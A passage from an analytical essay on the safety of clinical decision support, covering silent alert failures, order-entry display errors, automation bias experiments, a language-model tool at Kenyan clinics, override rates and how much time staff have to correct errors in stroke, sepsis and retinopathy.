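The fourth involved a reminder to prescribe aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease. To find out which patients already took one, the reminder relied on a separate service that sorted drugs into classes. After a restart, a database problem caused that service to report that the class contained no drugs. The reminder then appeared for every patient with the disease, including those already taking one of these drugs.

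| Fault | Duration | How people noticed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid reminder missed new patients | Just over three years | By chance, when an investigator demonstrated the system | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead-test reminder stopped | 850 days | Investigators graphed old alert data, after someone had already corrected the rule | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Upgrade produced false reminders | A few days | Many users complained at once | 859,182 extra alerts |
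| Aspirin reminder appeared for treated patients | 19 days | Users complained almost at once, but finding the cause took weeks | 69,592 extra alerts |

The investigators estimated the effects by comparing the number of alerts during each fault with the number expected from the periods before and after it. They did not trace what happened to patients. The faults affected far fewer patients than alerts, because the same alert can appear repeatedly for one person. There is reason to think the missing thyroid checks mattered. Rørth, Westergaard and colleagues, in *Amiodarone‐related thyroid dysfunction and associated outcomes in patients with heart failure*, found that patients on the drug who developed thyroid trouble had a 30% higher risk of dying or entering hospital with heart failure within a year. But this is an association, and doctors may have ordered many of the tests without a reminder.

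The faults that produced extra alerts were discovered within days because they annoyed people. The two that removed alerts lasted for years, since a doctor who sees no reminder usually assumes that none is needed. A hospital that relies on users to report faults will therefore mostly hear about false alarms, and a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the tool rarely misses cases.

Users are nevertheless the main source of reports. The Boston team also surveyed 29 senior doctors responsible for computer systems at American health care organisations. Twenty-seven (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction at some time, and 19 had malfunctions at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, compared with nine from ongoing tests and six from performance reports. The sample was small and the doctors chose whether to reply, so the survey cannot be used to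 estimate a national rate. Thomas and colleagues, citing the survey, mistakenly give 93% as the share who had a malfunction in the past year.

The 2022 series by Wright and colleagues describes similar faults in commercial systems, including nine cases in which software failed to take proper account of how patients receive a drug. One alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not already receiving any. Its list of treatments included varenicline, which was available as a tablet. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, the software automatically added it to the list, although nobody at the hospital had changed the alert. The alert then stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. One of the investigators checked the alert after happening to see an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

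Alerts recommending beta-blockers for heart patients failed at several organisations because the patients were using beta-blocker eye drops for glaucoma. A false alarm about cyclosporine was easier to find because a doctor overrode it with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Making rules treat each form of a drug separately can prevent such errors, but it can also cause others. One organisation had switched off its duplicate-treatment warning for drugs given by different routes. This avoided pointless warnings about shampoos, but it also meant that no warning appeared when a patient was receiving two blood thinners, one by mouth and one by injection.

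Faulty data can make an otherwise promising tool unusable. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of warnings shown to pharmacists, mentions a trial of alerts about drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. The researchers stopped the trial early because the software wrongly classified some drugs as unsafe and some patients as pregnant.

### Dosing displays and duplicate orders

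In the Boston cases, the software gave advice that its designers had not intended. Doctors at a 750-bed American teaching hospital, which had used one order-entry system since 1997, treated a display as advice though it was not meant to give any. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues interviewed and observed staff there, then surveyed 261 junior doctors, for *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005).

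When a doctor ordered a drug, the screen listed the sizes in which the pharmacy stocked it. Many doctors mistook these for recommended doses. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy bought 10-milligram tablets, the screen displayed 10 milligrams, and some doctors ordered that as the usual or smallest effective dose. In the previous three months, 73% of the doctors had used the display to find a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed, and 82% to find the range of doses. The list was an accurate record of stock and misled doctors only when they were hurried and didn't know the drug. A purchasing decision in the pharmacy could then change what patients received.

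The same system made it easy to order a drug twice. Starting a drug and cancelling one were separate tasks, so a doctor who wanted to change a dose could enter the new order and leave the old one running. Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take up to 20 screens. Of the doctors, 51% said that this fragmented display had delayed a cancellation by several hours or more, and 22% said it happened at least a few times a week. Staff put reminders to renew antibiotics on the paper chart, but doctors ordered drugs on the electronic one, and 83% of doctors had seen an unintended gap in a patient's antibiotics. In one case, an order for a drug to prevent organ rejection was missing from the main list and never reached the pharmacy, and staff overlooked it for six days.

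Koppel and colleagues identified 22 such risks without having set out to find them. The idea that order entry might increase errors emerged from their open-ended interviews. Except for a few incidents, they recorded risks rather than injuries. Pharmacists at the hospital reviewed every order and rejected about 4%, which would have stopped some of the errors, but an order for a single 10-milligram tablet would not have looked alarming.

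Critics objected strongly that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had examined it at a single hospital, which no longer used it (American Medical News, 2005). These objections limit how far the percentages apply elsewhere. They cast less doubt on the mechanism, since a modern screen can also display a stock list that doctors read as advice. A more serious limitation, which Koppel and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not compare the system with paper ordering, so their results cannot show whether order entry caused more errors than it prevented.

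Later evidence confirms that duplicate orders depend partly on the display. In *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019) studied an emergency department with 184,694 patients before and after it added a visual cue to the ordering screen. Unintentional duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans, without pop-ups interrupting the doctor. Duplicate drug orders did not change significantly. In a national survey of Swiss physicians, *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, some reported that their software had missed duplicate drug orders. Others said it flagged drugs as duplicates when they belonged to different stages of treatment, such as recovery from an anaesthetic and the later stay on the ward.

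### How unexpected these faults were

Not all of these faults are system accidents in Perrow's sense, which requires several failures to interact in a way nobody anticipated. The amiodarone reminder broke because of one change, and a programmer who knew how the rule worked would have predicted the result. The lead-test reminder comes closer, since a mistaken edit, a neglected log, a defective log and the lack of a test for unrelated rules all contributed. But the edit alone stopped the reminder, and the other failures mainly hid the problem.

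In *Automation, interaction, complexity, and failure*, Wears, Cook and Perry attribute the breakdown of an automated drug-dispensing unit in an emergency department to an unforeseen interaction between independently designed and installed components.

Scholars disagree about whether even famous disasters came from unforeseeable interactions or ordinary mistakes. According to Kroll and colleagues, investigators of Chernobyl found no specific failed component and no departure from procedure, but Perrow blames avoidable mistakes. They disagree partly about how much designers and managers should have known.

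Much is now known about how decision support fails. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns of failure across organisations and record systems, including updates to codes, software upgrades and the transfer of rules from one computing environment to another. A hospital that changes a drug code today can't reasonably call a broken alert unforeseeable. But Perrow's definition of complexity also covers invisible interactions, and there is strong evidence that decision support has these. People knew in general that codes change, but the Boston hospital still took three years to discover that one change had disabled a reminder. Rule-based decision support is therefore complex mainly because its connections are hard to see, even though each is simple once someone has found it.

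### What learned models add

A learned model, such as a machine-learning risk score, depends on the same data entry, interfaces and code lists as a rule does. It also adds some new difficulties.

A complex model's reasoning can be opaque. The Boston investigators could read the lead-test rule and find the two stray conditions, but a model with hundreds of weighted variables has no single line to correct. The effects of a fault may also be less distinct. If a drug's code changes, a rule that depends on it may stop working, and a graph of its alerts will eventually show the drop. A risk model that uses the drug as one variable among many may treat new patients as not taking it and still produce a score for each of them, slightly too high or too low.

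Decision support can also go wrong because of data shift, a change in the patients or in how staff record information about them. A hospital that opens a cancer centre will have patients unlike those in the model's training data. Changes in recording are harder to notice. Suppose nurses used to measure a blood chemical at night only when a patient worried them. A model could learn that a night-time measurement is a sign of danger, whatever the result. If the hospital then makes the test routine, the model will overestimate the risk for many patients, even though neither their health nor the software has changed.

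A model's output can also alter the data that people later use to judge it. Suppose a score flags 100 patients as likely to develop kidney injury, and 30 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors stop harmful drugs, which prevents 20 of the injuries. The records now show 10 injuries among the 100 flagged patients, so only 10% of the alerts appear correct, when 30% were. If developers retrain the model on these records, the new version may rate similar patients as low risk and stop flagging them. Alerts can also make a model seem better than it is if they lead doctors to test flagged patients more thoroughly, and so to find more disease in them than in others.

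The choice of what to predict can also cause errors. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health care organisations used to allocate extra care to high-risk patients. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients had lower health spending than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were concerned about bias but did not see that the stand-in had introduced it. The error came from combining the model with an unequal health system. The model could have done well on a test of how accurately it predicted costs, and only a comparison with patients' actual health would reveal the error.

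### Searching for interactions in advance

The faults above came to light through complaints, chance or research after the event. Thomas and colleagues used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such problems systematically at the VA. Leveson, one of the critics of Perrow's chart, co-wrote both their report and the method's handbook. STPA treats safety as a matter of control, so analysts look for situations in which a person or software could give a harmful instruction, or fail to give a necessary one, even if no part has broken.

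The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a patient, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. At the VA, for instance, groups of clinicians request rules, a technical team writes them, the software issues alerts and clinicians treat patients. For each action in the diagram, the analysts consider four possibilities:

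- nobody takes the action when it is needed
- someone takes it when it is harmful
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

Finally, they work out how each could happen. In one entry, no clinician has reported a broken rule, so the technical team doesn't know about it and doesn't repair it.

The analysis found that few people were in a position to understand the system. Three or four people managed the VA's roughly 4,000 rules. About a third of the rules came from the company that supplied the electronic record, and some of these were several versions out of date because the company did not reliably announce new ones. The company's rules often did not fit the VA's standards, so the technical team wrote extra rules to fill the gaps. The company's later updates could then conflict with these additions. Staff had already seen near misses in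 which a change to a code or the name of an order disrupted a rule.

The VA would also have struggled to notice a silent failure. It kept detailed logs for only 30 days, whereas the Boston investigators had needed years of data to see the gradual decline in amiodarone reminders. Nobody was responsible for checking whether a rule still worked or still matched medical guidelines. The VA carefully recorded the reason for each rule when approving it, but had no formal way to link that record to the rule in use. Even the available figures were hard to interpret, because the apparent override rate of about 90% included messages whose only button was "OK".

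These findings describe weaknesses and possible routes to harm but do not measure how often patients were hurt, and the authors say their lists are not exhaustive. Many of the scenarios, including the conflict over dosing weights, came from interviews with people who already knew about the problems. The study is therefore good evidence that the method can gather scattered knowledge and show how one team's decisions affect another's work, but weaker evidence that it can predict an interaction nobody in the organisation has yet encountered.

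## Judging clinician review: when a human check catches errors

The first premise of the argument for loose coupling is that a clinician reviews the output of decision support before it affects the patient. This review prevents harm from a hidden fault if the clinician recognises that the output is wrong. But a clinician can read and approve an output without noticing the error. Judging the premise for a particular tool requires knowing how often reviewers correct the tool when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right.

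### What a check needs

A reviewer needs five things to catch a tool's errors:

- information other than the tool's output
- enough time to use that information
- the skill to disagree with the tool
- the authority to override it
- some chance of noticing an error when the tool is silent

Without other information, a reviewer can only judge whether the output looks plausible. Michigan Public (2026) reports a case in which the clinician had more information. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day, and credits AI Consult, the language-model tool at Penda Health's clinics. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The model works from what clinicians type, so it did not have the sound of the heart as evidence. A single case does not show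 how often this happens.

A doctor who doubts a drug warning may have to examine the patient again or call a relative to check it, and on a busy shift it is quicker to accept the warning.

The skill a clinician needs to review a tool's output depends on what the tool does. In *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, Nystrom (2020) separates tools that extend a clinician's abilities from tools that take over part of the work. A monitor that plots a patient's pulse and blood pressure makes a pattern easier to see, but the nurse still has to interpret it. When software makes the diagnosis, the clinician monitors and evaluates the software instead. To do this, the clinician needs to be able to make the diagnosis too, and this skill may fade with disuse.

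A clinician's authority to override the system matters most when something unexpected has happened. *Accidents, Normal* argues that complex systems call for decentralised decisions, because only the people close to the work can make sense of small failures that interact. If a nurse needs a senior doctor's permission to depart from a risk score, the decision rests with someone who may not have seen the patient. Formal authority may not be enough, however, as the nurse in the Septra case gave the 38½ tablets despite having doubts about them.

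The fifth condition is the hardest to meet because when the system misses a case, the clinician has nothing to review. The clinician can catch the error only during work they would have done anyway, such as a routine examination.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough independent checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

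### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

Adding a reviewer can increase the number of errors, because reviewers sometimes overrule a tool that was right. In a hypothetical example, a tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The reviewer overrides 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which creates 45 new errors. The review then reduces total errors only if the reviewer corrects more than 45 of the tool's 100 errors.

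| | Tool alone | Reviewer corrects 60 | Reviewer corrects 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors remaining | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Total errors | 100 | 85 | 115 |

If the reviewer corrects 45 of the tool's 100 errors, the total number of errors stays the same. More generally, if the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer wrongly overrides a share *w* of its correct outputs, review reduces the total only if the reviewer corrects more than a share *w*(1 − *e*)/*e* of the tool's errors. Here that share is 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 0.45.

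The formula implies that the more accurate a tool is, the fewer of its correct outputs a reviewer can override before review adds more errors than it removes. Suppose the tool is wrong in only 20 of the 1,000 cases. A reviewer who overrides 5% of the 980 correct outputs adds 49 errors, so the total rises even if the reviewer catches all 20 of the tool's mistakes.

This arithmetic counts all errors equally, but they are seldom equally harmful. If each of the tool's errors does as much harm as three wrong overrides, then correcting 30 of them prevents twice as much harm as the 45 wrong overrides cause. A hospital may reasonably keep a reviewer who increases the total number of errors but prevents the worst ones.

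The total also doesn't measure how tightly coupled the system is. The reviewer who corrects 60 errors improves the service overall but still lets 40 through. Whether those 40 patients are harmed depends on how much time remains to correct the errors and who else might notice them.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often reviewers correct a tool by giving them advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, which did not actually exist. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility,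 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. If the rates in the table apply to the last 40 images, someone who accepted every suggestion would make 12 errors, a very experienced radiologist about 11.5, and an inexperienced one about 15.

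These numbers do not apply directly to hospitals. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later images, and radiologists might behave differently with a tool they had used for months. They might target their checks better because they had learned its weaknesses, or check it less because it had rarely been wrong. The experiment also compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so it cannot show how the radiologists would have performed without suggestions.

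*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice reduced their accuracy significantly below baseline. Wrong advice can therefore lead clinicians away from an answer they would have reached themselves.

*Cognitive reshaping* reports that having software explain its reasoning does not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increases trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* is more optimistic about explanations, arguing that a language model can help a physician verify a diagnosis by stating in ordinary words why it seems likely.

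One likely reason is that the tool's explanation is not independent information. A program that mistakes a shadow for a fracture can also describe the fracture convincingly. An explanation is more useful if it directs the reviewer to something outside the software. For example, a doctor can check the claim "Potassium was 6.1 this morning" against the laboratory's report.

Language models may make wrong advice more persuasive because they write fluently and sound confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. However, the review for psychologists cites a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced model showed significant automation bias, deferring to the model even when it was wrong.

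Reviewers can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial in which some physicians could consult a language model and others had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median reasoning score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

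This is not enough evidence for hospitals to remove the physician. The physicians could consult a model but were not given a finished answer to approve, and some may never have obtained the model's best answer. The case writers had also already selected the relevant facts, which somebody has to find in a clinic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of this kind have used written cases or structured tasks, whereas in a real consultation the physician is still gathering information and forming ideas.

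A trial in real clinical care found less sign of deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with notes by other physicians. If physicians had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have looked different. A program trained to tell the notes apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would be the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot. The comparison also did not examine how physicians responded when the chatbot was wrong.

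### Clinicians who kept the decision: the Kenyan clinics

AI Consult reverses the usual order of review. In the mammography experiment, radiologists saw the machine's suggestion before giving a grade. At Penda, the model comments only after the clinician has typed a diagnosis or plan. Clinicians therefore form their own view before reading the model's comments, and are free to keep it.

Korom and colleagues studied this arrangement over nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. At 15 clinics, Penda gave the tool to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

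The size of the effect is uncertain. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. They could judge only what clinicians had written down, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. After eight days, similar shares of patients said they were not feeling better (3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without).

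The improvement took more than installing the software. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower among clinicians with the tool, which may have been chance. Penda's staff watched clinicians work and found two problems with timing. Responses slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, so engineers rewrote the code until the average response took under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

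Penda also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. Managers told each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues' and offered coaching. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20%. This probably helped patients, because Penda had reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally high quality. But the measure has a weakness as a safeguard against bad advice, because it rewards clinicians for satisfying the model whether or not the model is right. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A clinician who sensibly ignored such an alert would have a worse score.

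The study also shows that the model's colour ratings were informative, but a green rating, meaning no concern, was far from a guarantee that the panel would find no error. The physician panel found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the model's last comment on treatment was red and in 34% where it was green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46% and 21%.

Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The tick saved them time, but it also made the absence of an alert look like approval.

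Penda's safety reports include similar misses. Staff filed 12 reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three cases, though, it failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. One infant with a fever and low oxygen died after the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not display reliably, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

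The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested the tool without extra incentives or enforcement. Clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but treatment failed about equally often in both groups. The trial found no safety concerns, but it was too small to detect rare, severe harm.

Both studies support the claim that clinicians can keep control of decisions while a language model comments on their work. They are weaker evidence that clinicians reject bad advice, because neither study planted errors to test this. The trial recorded how far clinicians followed the advice in 1,000 red alerts, but its experts rated the advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 of them, too few to estimate reliably how often clinicians reject such advice.

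### What override rates show

Planting errors in live care would be dangerous, so hospitals tend to rely on the override rate, which their software already records. This is the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss or do not follow. It varies widely, partly because people count different things. The VA's rate of about 90% included messages that staff could only acknowledge. In the Kenyan trial, the rate for red alerts was about 23% or 80%, depending on whether partly following the advice counts as an override.

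A high override rate is often a symptom of alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many unhelpful alerts that they stop reading them. It can also mean that clinicians are reviewing alerts well and most of the alerts are wrong. Suppose two wards each receive 100 alerts, 10 of them important, and staff on each ward act on 10 and dismiss 90, an override rate of 90%. Staff on the first ward act on all 10 important alerts, while staff on the second choose more or less at random and act on only one important alert.

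A low override rate is equally ambiguous, since clinicians might be agreeing with a good tool or approving everything. Override rates also exclude cases in which the tool should have raised an alert but did not.

To interpret the rate, a hospital has to know which alerts were right. Patient Safety Solutions' *ECRI Partnership Whitepaper on Alert Fatigue* (2021) summarises advice from a group convened by ECRI, a patient safety organisation. The group recommends that hospitals record how many alerts appeared, who received them, whether each alert was appropriate, what the recipient did and what effect it had.

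It also helps to know what clinicians would have done without the alert. Penda could find this out because it also ran AI Consult for the clinicians who did not have access to it, recording the alerts without displaying them. At the start of the study, between 35% and 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so displaying the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda could not have learned this by studying only the clinicians who saw them.

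It is safer to plant errors in a simulation. Nystrom complains that manufacturers often test decision support on ordinary cases that show it in a good light, and recommends exercises designed to reveal when and how it could fail. A hospital could give some clinicians recommendations that contain errors and others error-free ones, as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, did. It could also leave out some alerts that should appear. Counting the errors clinicians correct and the correct outputs they override gives the two numbers used in the break-even formula. The result will probably overstate how well clinicians review in practice, because people tend to look harder when they know they are in an exercise.

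Hospitals can test remedies in a similar way. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) meant to make doctors less willing to accept a flawed recommendation.

### Designed checks and lucky ones

Even effective clinician review complicates the claim that decision support is loosely coupled. In Perrow's table, tightly coupled systems have buffers that are deliberately designed in, while loosely coupled systems have buffers that happen to be available. A hospital that requires a doctor to sign off on every recommendation has designed in a buffer. The sign-off is therefore evidence of tight coupling on a literal reading of the table, but evidence of loose coupling according to the first premise.

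The best reply is that Perrow's row describes which safeguards a system leaves room for. A tightly coupled system relies on planned safeguards because it leaves no room for others, but adding one does not necessarily make a system tighter. The separation rules in air traffic control are as deliberate as any sign-off, and Perrow credits them with loosening the system. They give people room to correct a mistake before it leads to a collision.

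A clinician's sign-off can loosen coupling if the order really waits for it and the clinician can choose a different treatment. It then changes the answers to Perrow's questions about delay, alternative methods and buffers. Those answers change little if the clinician only has to click "accept" on a recommendation the software has already filled in.

A practical test is to suppose that the sign-off has failed, for example because a doctor has approved ten times the correct dose of a drug. If the pharmacy delivers the drug an hour later, a pharmacist may query the quantity, the nurse may wonder why she needs so many vials, or the patient may remark that she usually takes one tablet. The system is loosely coupled because the sign-off was one safeguard among several. If approval starts an infusion pump immediately, the system is tightly coupled however conscientious the doctor is, because no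 later check can stop the error from reaching the patient.

A mandatory sign-off shows that designers expected errors at that point and assigned someone to look for them. If a nurse, pharmacist or patient also has an ordinary chance of noticing a mistake, the system has room to catch errors that nobody expected.

Someone might object that a hospital should not rely on luck for its safety, since no manager can arrange for an observant relative to be at the bedside. Catching an error by luck also does not prove that a system is loosely coupled. Three Mile Island was a tightly coupled plant, but a person who arrived about two hours into the accident had an insight that, according to *Accidents, Normal*, may have saved the rest of the core from melting.

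The objection holds for single events, but a hospital can affect how likely such catches are. They are more likely if several people handle the order or meet the patient, if those people have different information, and if enough time remains to act. Reports of near misses often record who noticed the problem. If it was usually someone with no duty to check, the planned checks are weaker than they appear on paper.

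Adding sign-offs is a poor substitute for a well-designed check. *Accidents, Normal* cites work by the political scientist Scott Sagan suggesting that redundant safeguards may do more harm than good. In a hospital, a doctor may approve a doubtful order because a pharmacist will check it, while the pharmacist assumes that the doctor has already thought about it. Perrow also observes that investigators usually blame operators first, which makes better training look like a sufficient remedy. After a missed error, a hospital may therefore retrain the doctor who signed the order without changing the design of the check.

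The value of a second reviewer depends on whether that person misses the same errors as the first. Suppose the first reviewer catches 60 of a tool's 100 errors. If the second catches 60% of the remaining 40, 16 get through. If both rely on the same screen and the same misleading summary, the second may catch none of those 40 and still override some correct outputs. A hospital adding a second check will usually gain more by giving the second reviewer a different source of information. For instance, it could ask the nurse to compare the dose with the medicines the patient brought from home rather than approve the same screen again.

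## Judging time and alternatives: whether an error can be corrected before harm

Clinicians miss some errors in review. Whether those errors harm patients depends on the other two premises of the argument for loose coupling: that staff have enough time to notice and correct a mistake, and that they have another way to reach the right diagnosis or treatment. The second premise depends on the first, because an alternative helps only if staff can use it in time.

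### The time-slack test

Time slack is the time between an error and irreversible harm, less the time needed to notice and correct the error. As a formula:

slack = *H* − (*N* + *C*)

The slack is *H* − *N* − *C*, where *H* is the time from the error to irreversible harm, *N* is the time until someone notices the error, and *C* is the time it then takes to correct it. If the slack is positive, staff can prevent the harm.

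Suppose software recommends a drug that will permanently damage a patient's kidneys after 72 hours. A routine blood test at 36 hours reveals the problem, and a doctor stops the drug an hour later. The slack is 72 − (36 + 1), or 35 hours. If the ward does this test only once a week, the same mistake could go unnoticed until long after the damage is permanent. The disease and the treatment determine how long staff have before harm occurs, and whether they notice the error in that time depends largely on how the hospital organises its work.

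The time to harm, the time to notice and the time to correct are all easy to misjudge. Doctors usually count the time to harm from the start of an illness, but much of that time may have passed before the software makes its error. The time to notice is usually much longer for a missed case than for a false alarm. The time to correct covers everything between recognising the mistake and treating the patient effectively, such as finding a doctor with the authority to change the plan, fetching a drug or freeing an operating theatre.

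The formula also treats irreversible harm as a single moment. Many diseases cause damage continuously, so any delay allows some harm. In those cases a hospital can apply the test to one specified outcome, such as permanent loss of speech, or estimate how much delay the error adds and how much harm each extra hour causes.

### Stroke, sepsis and diabetic eye disease

Stroke leaves the least time of the three. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, group it with cardiac arrest and major trauma as conditions in which a delay of minutes to hours is decisive. When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, tissue keeps dying until doctors restore blood flow. They normally give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms, although scans can identify some patients who may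 benefit later. Beyond these limits treatment is no longer worth its risks, but delay within them still does harm.

Suppose a patient has a brain scan two and a half hours after the first symptoms, which leaves two hours to give the drug, and the software misses the blockage. If a radiologist reads the scan 20 minutes later and the stroke team needs another 20 minutes to start treatment, there are 80 minutes of slack, and the patient has lost only the time the software would have saved. If nobody reads the scan until morning, it is too late to give the drug.

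For sepsis, the time available to correct an error is measured in hours, but doctors disagree about how many. Observational studies, which compare patients who happened to receive antibiotics sooner or later, have generally found more deaths with each hour of delay. The link is clearest in septic shock, when blood pressure falls dangerously low. These studies can understate the harm of delay because doctors treat the most obviously ill patients first. They can also overstate it if patients with vague symptoms, who tend to wait longer, are also frailer.

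PHANTASi, a Dutch trial, avoided this problem by randomising patients. Ambulance crews gave antibiotics to some patients with suspected sepsis before they reached hospital, and this did not reduce deaths. But few of the patients were in shock, so the trial provides little evidence about those for whom delay probably matters most. In 2021 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group that writes treatment guidelines, recommended antibiotics within an hour if shock is possible or sepsis is very likely. It allowed up to three hours if sepsis is only a possibility and the patient is not in shock, so that doctors can first look for other causes.

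Someone judging a sepsis tool should therefore test it against the time limits for both stable patients and patients in shock. A ward that usually corrects a missed alert in two hours is fast enough for a stable patient but too slow for one in shock. Only trials of the alerts can show whether they speed up treatment at all.

Diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina, usually develops over years. A person with no visible damage is unlikely to reach a sight-threatening stage within months, but someone with advanced disease can lose sight much sooner, and suddenly if a fragile vessel bleeds into the eye. A missed case usually goes unnoticed until the next photograph, often a year later, and the patient must then wait to see a specialist before the error can be corrected.

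Whether an error can be corrected before harm therefore depends on the patient, even when the tool is the same. If the tool misses early damage, next year's examination will probably catch the disease before it threatens sight, but if it misses advanced disease, a year may be too long to wait. Calling retinopathy a slow disease obscures this difference. It also overlooks patients who don't come back. If a patient misses the next appointment, no one may notice the error until sight has deteriorated.

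### How a full hospital loses its slack

Two of the three quantities in the formula grow when staff are busy. In an invented example, an alert misses a deteriorating patient, and the ward has six hours to treat them. Nurses check each patient at regular intervals and always recognise the problem at the next check.

| | Ordinary day | Busy night |
|---|---|---|
| Time between checks | 4 hours | 6 hours |
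| Average time to notice | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Longest time to notice | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Time to correct | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Average slack | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Smallest slack | 1 hour | −2 hours |

On an ordinary day, every patient receives treatment in time. On the busy night, the average slack is still positive, but staff reach some patients too late. Correction takes two hours, so staff must notice the problem within four hours. If deterioration is equally likely to begin at any point in the six hours between checks, they will miss that deadline for a third of the patients. An average over the whole year would hide these delays.

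The example assumes that each ward gets busy on its own. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes what happens when a whole hospital fills up. According to the paper, hospitals are usually loosely coupled. Each unit has its own staff and some freedom in how it operates, so other units can help when one is overloaded. If the intensive care unit is full, for example, a new patient can wait in the emergency room or the recovery room. When every unit is full, the units can no longer help each other this way, and a small event in one determines what the others can do.

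The phrase "going solid" comes from nuclear power workers' slang. A steam boiler is manageable as long as it contains both steam and water. If it fills completely with water, its behaviour changes suddenly and it becomes dangerous and hard to control.

Their main case comes from a large American hospital. Surgeons had almost finished a routine operation on patient A, but the recovery room was full. Patient B was there because intensive care, where B should have gone directly from surgery, had no free bed. Patient C, in intensive care, was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward was full too. Patient D, on the ward, was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. The relative's lateness was therefore holding up an operating theatre through a chain of three medically unrelated patients. The hospital remained in this condition for about five weeks.

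In another case, doctors had already anaesthetised a patient when they learned that no intensive care bed would be free afterwards, because the patient due to leave one had got worse. They cancelled the operation. The team had started without a confirmed bed because doing so had become routine.

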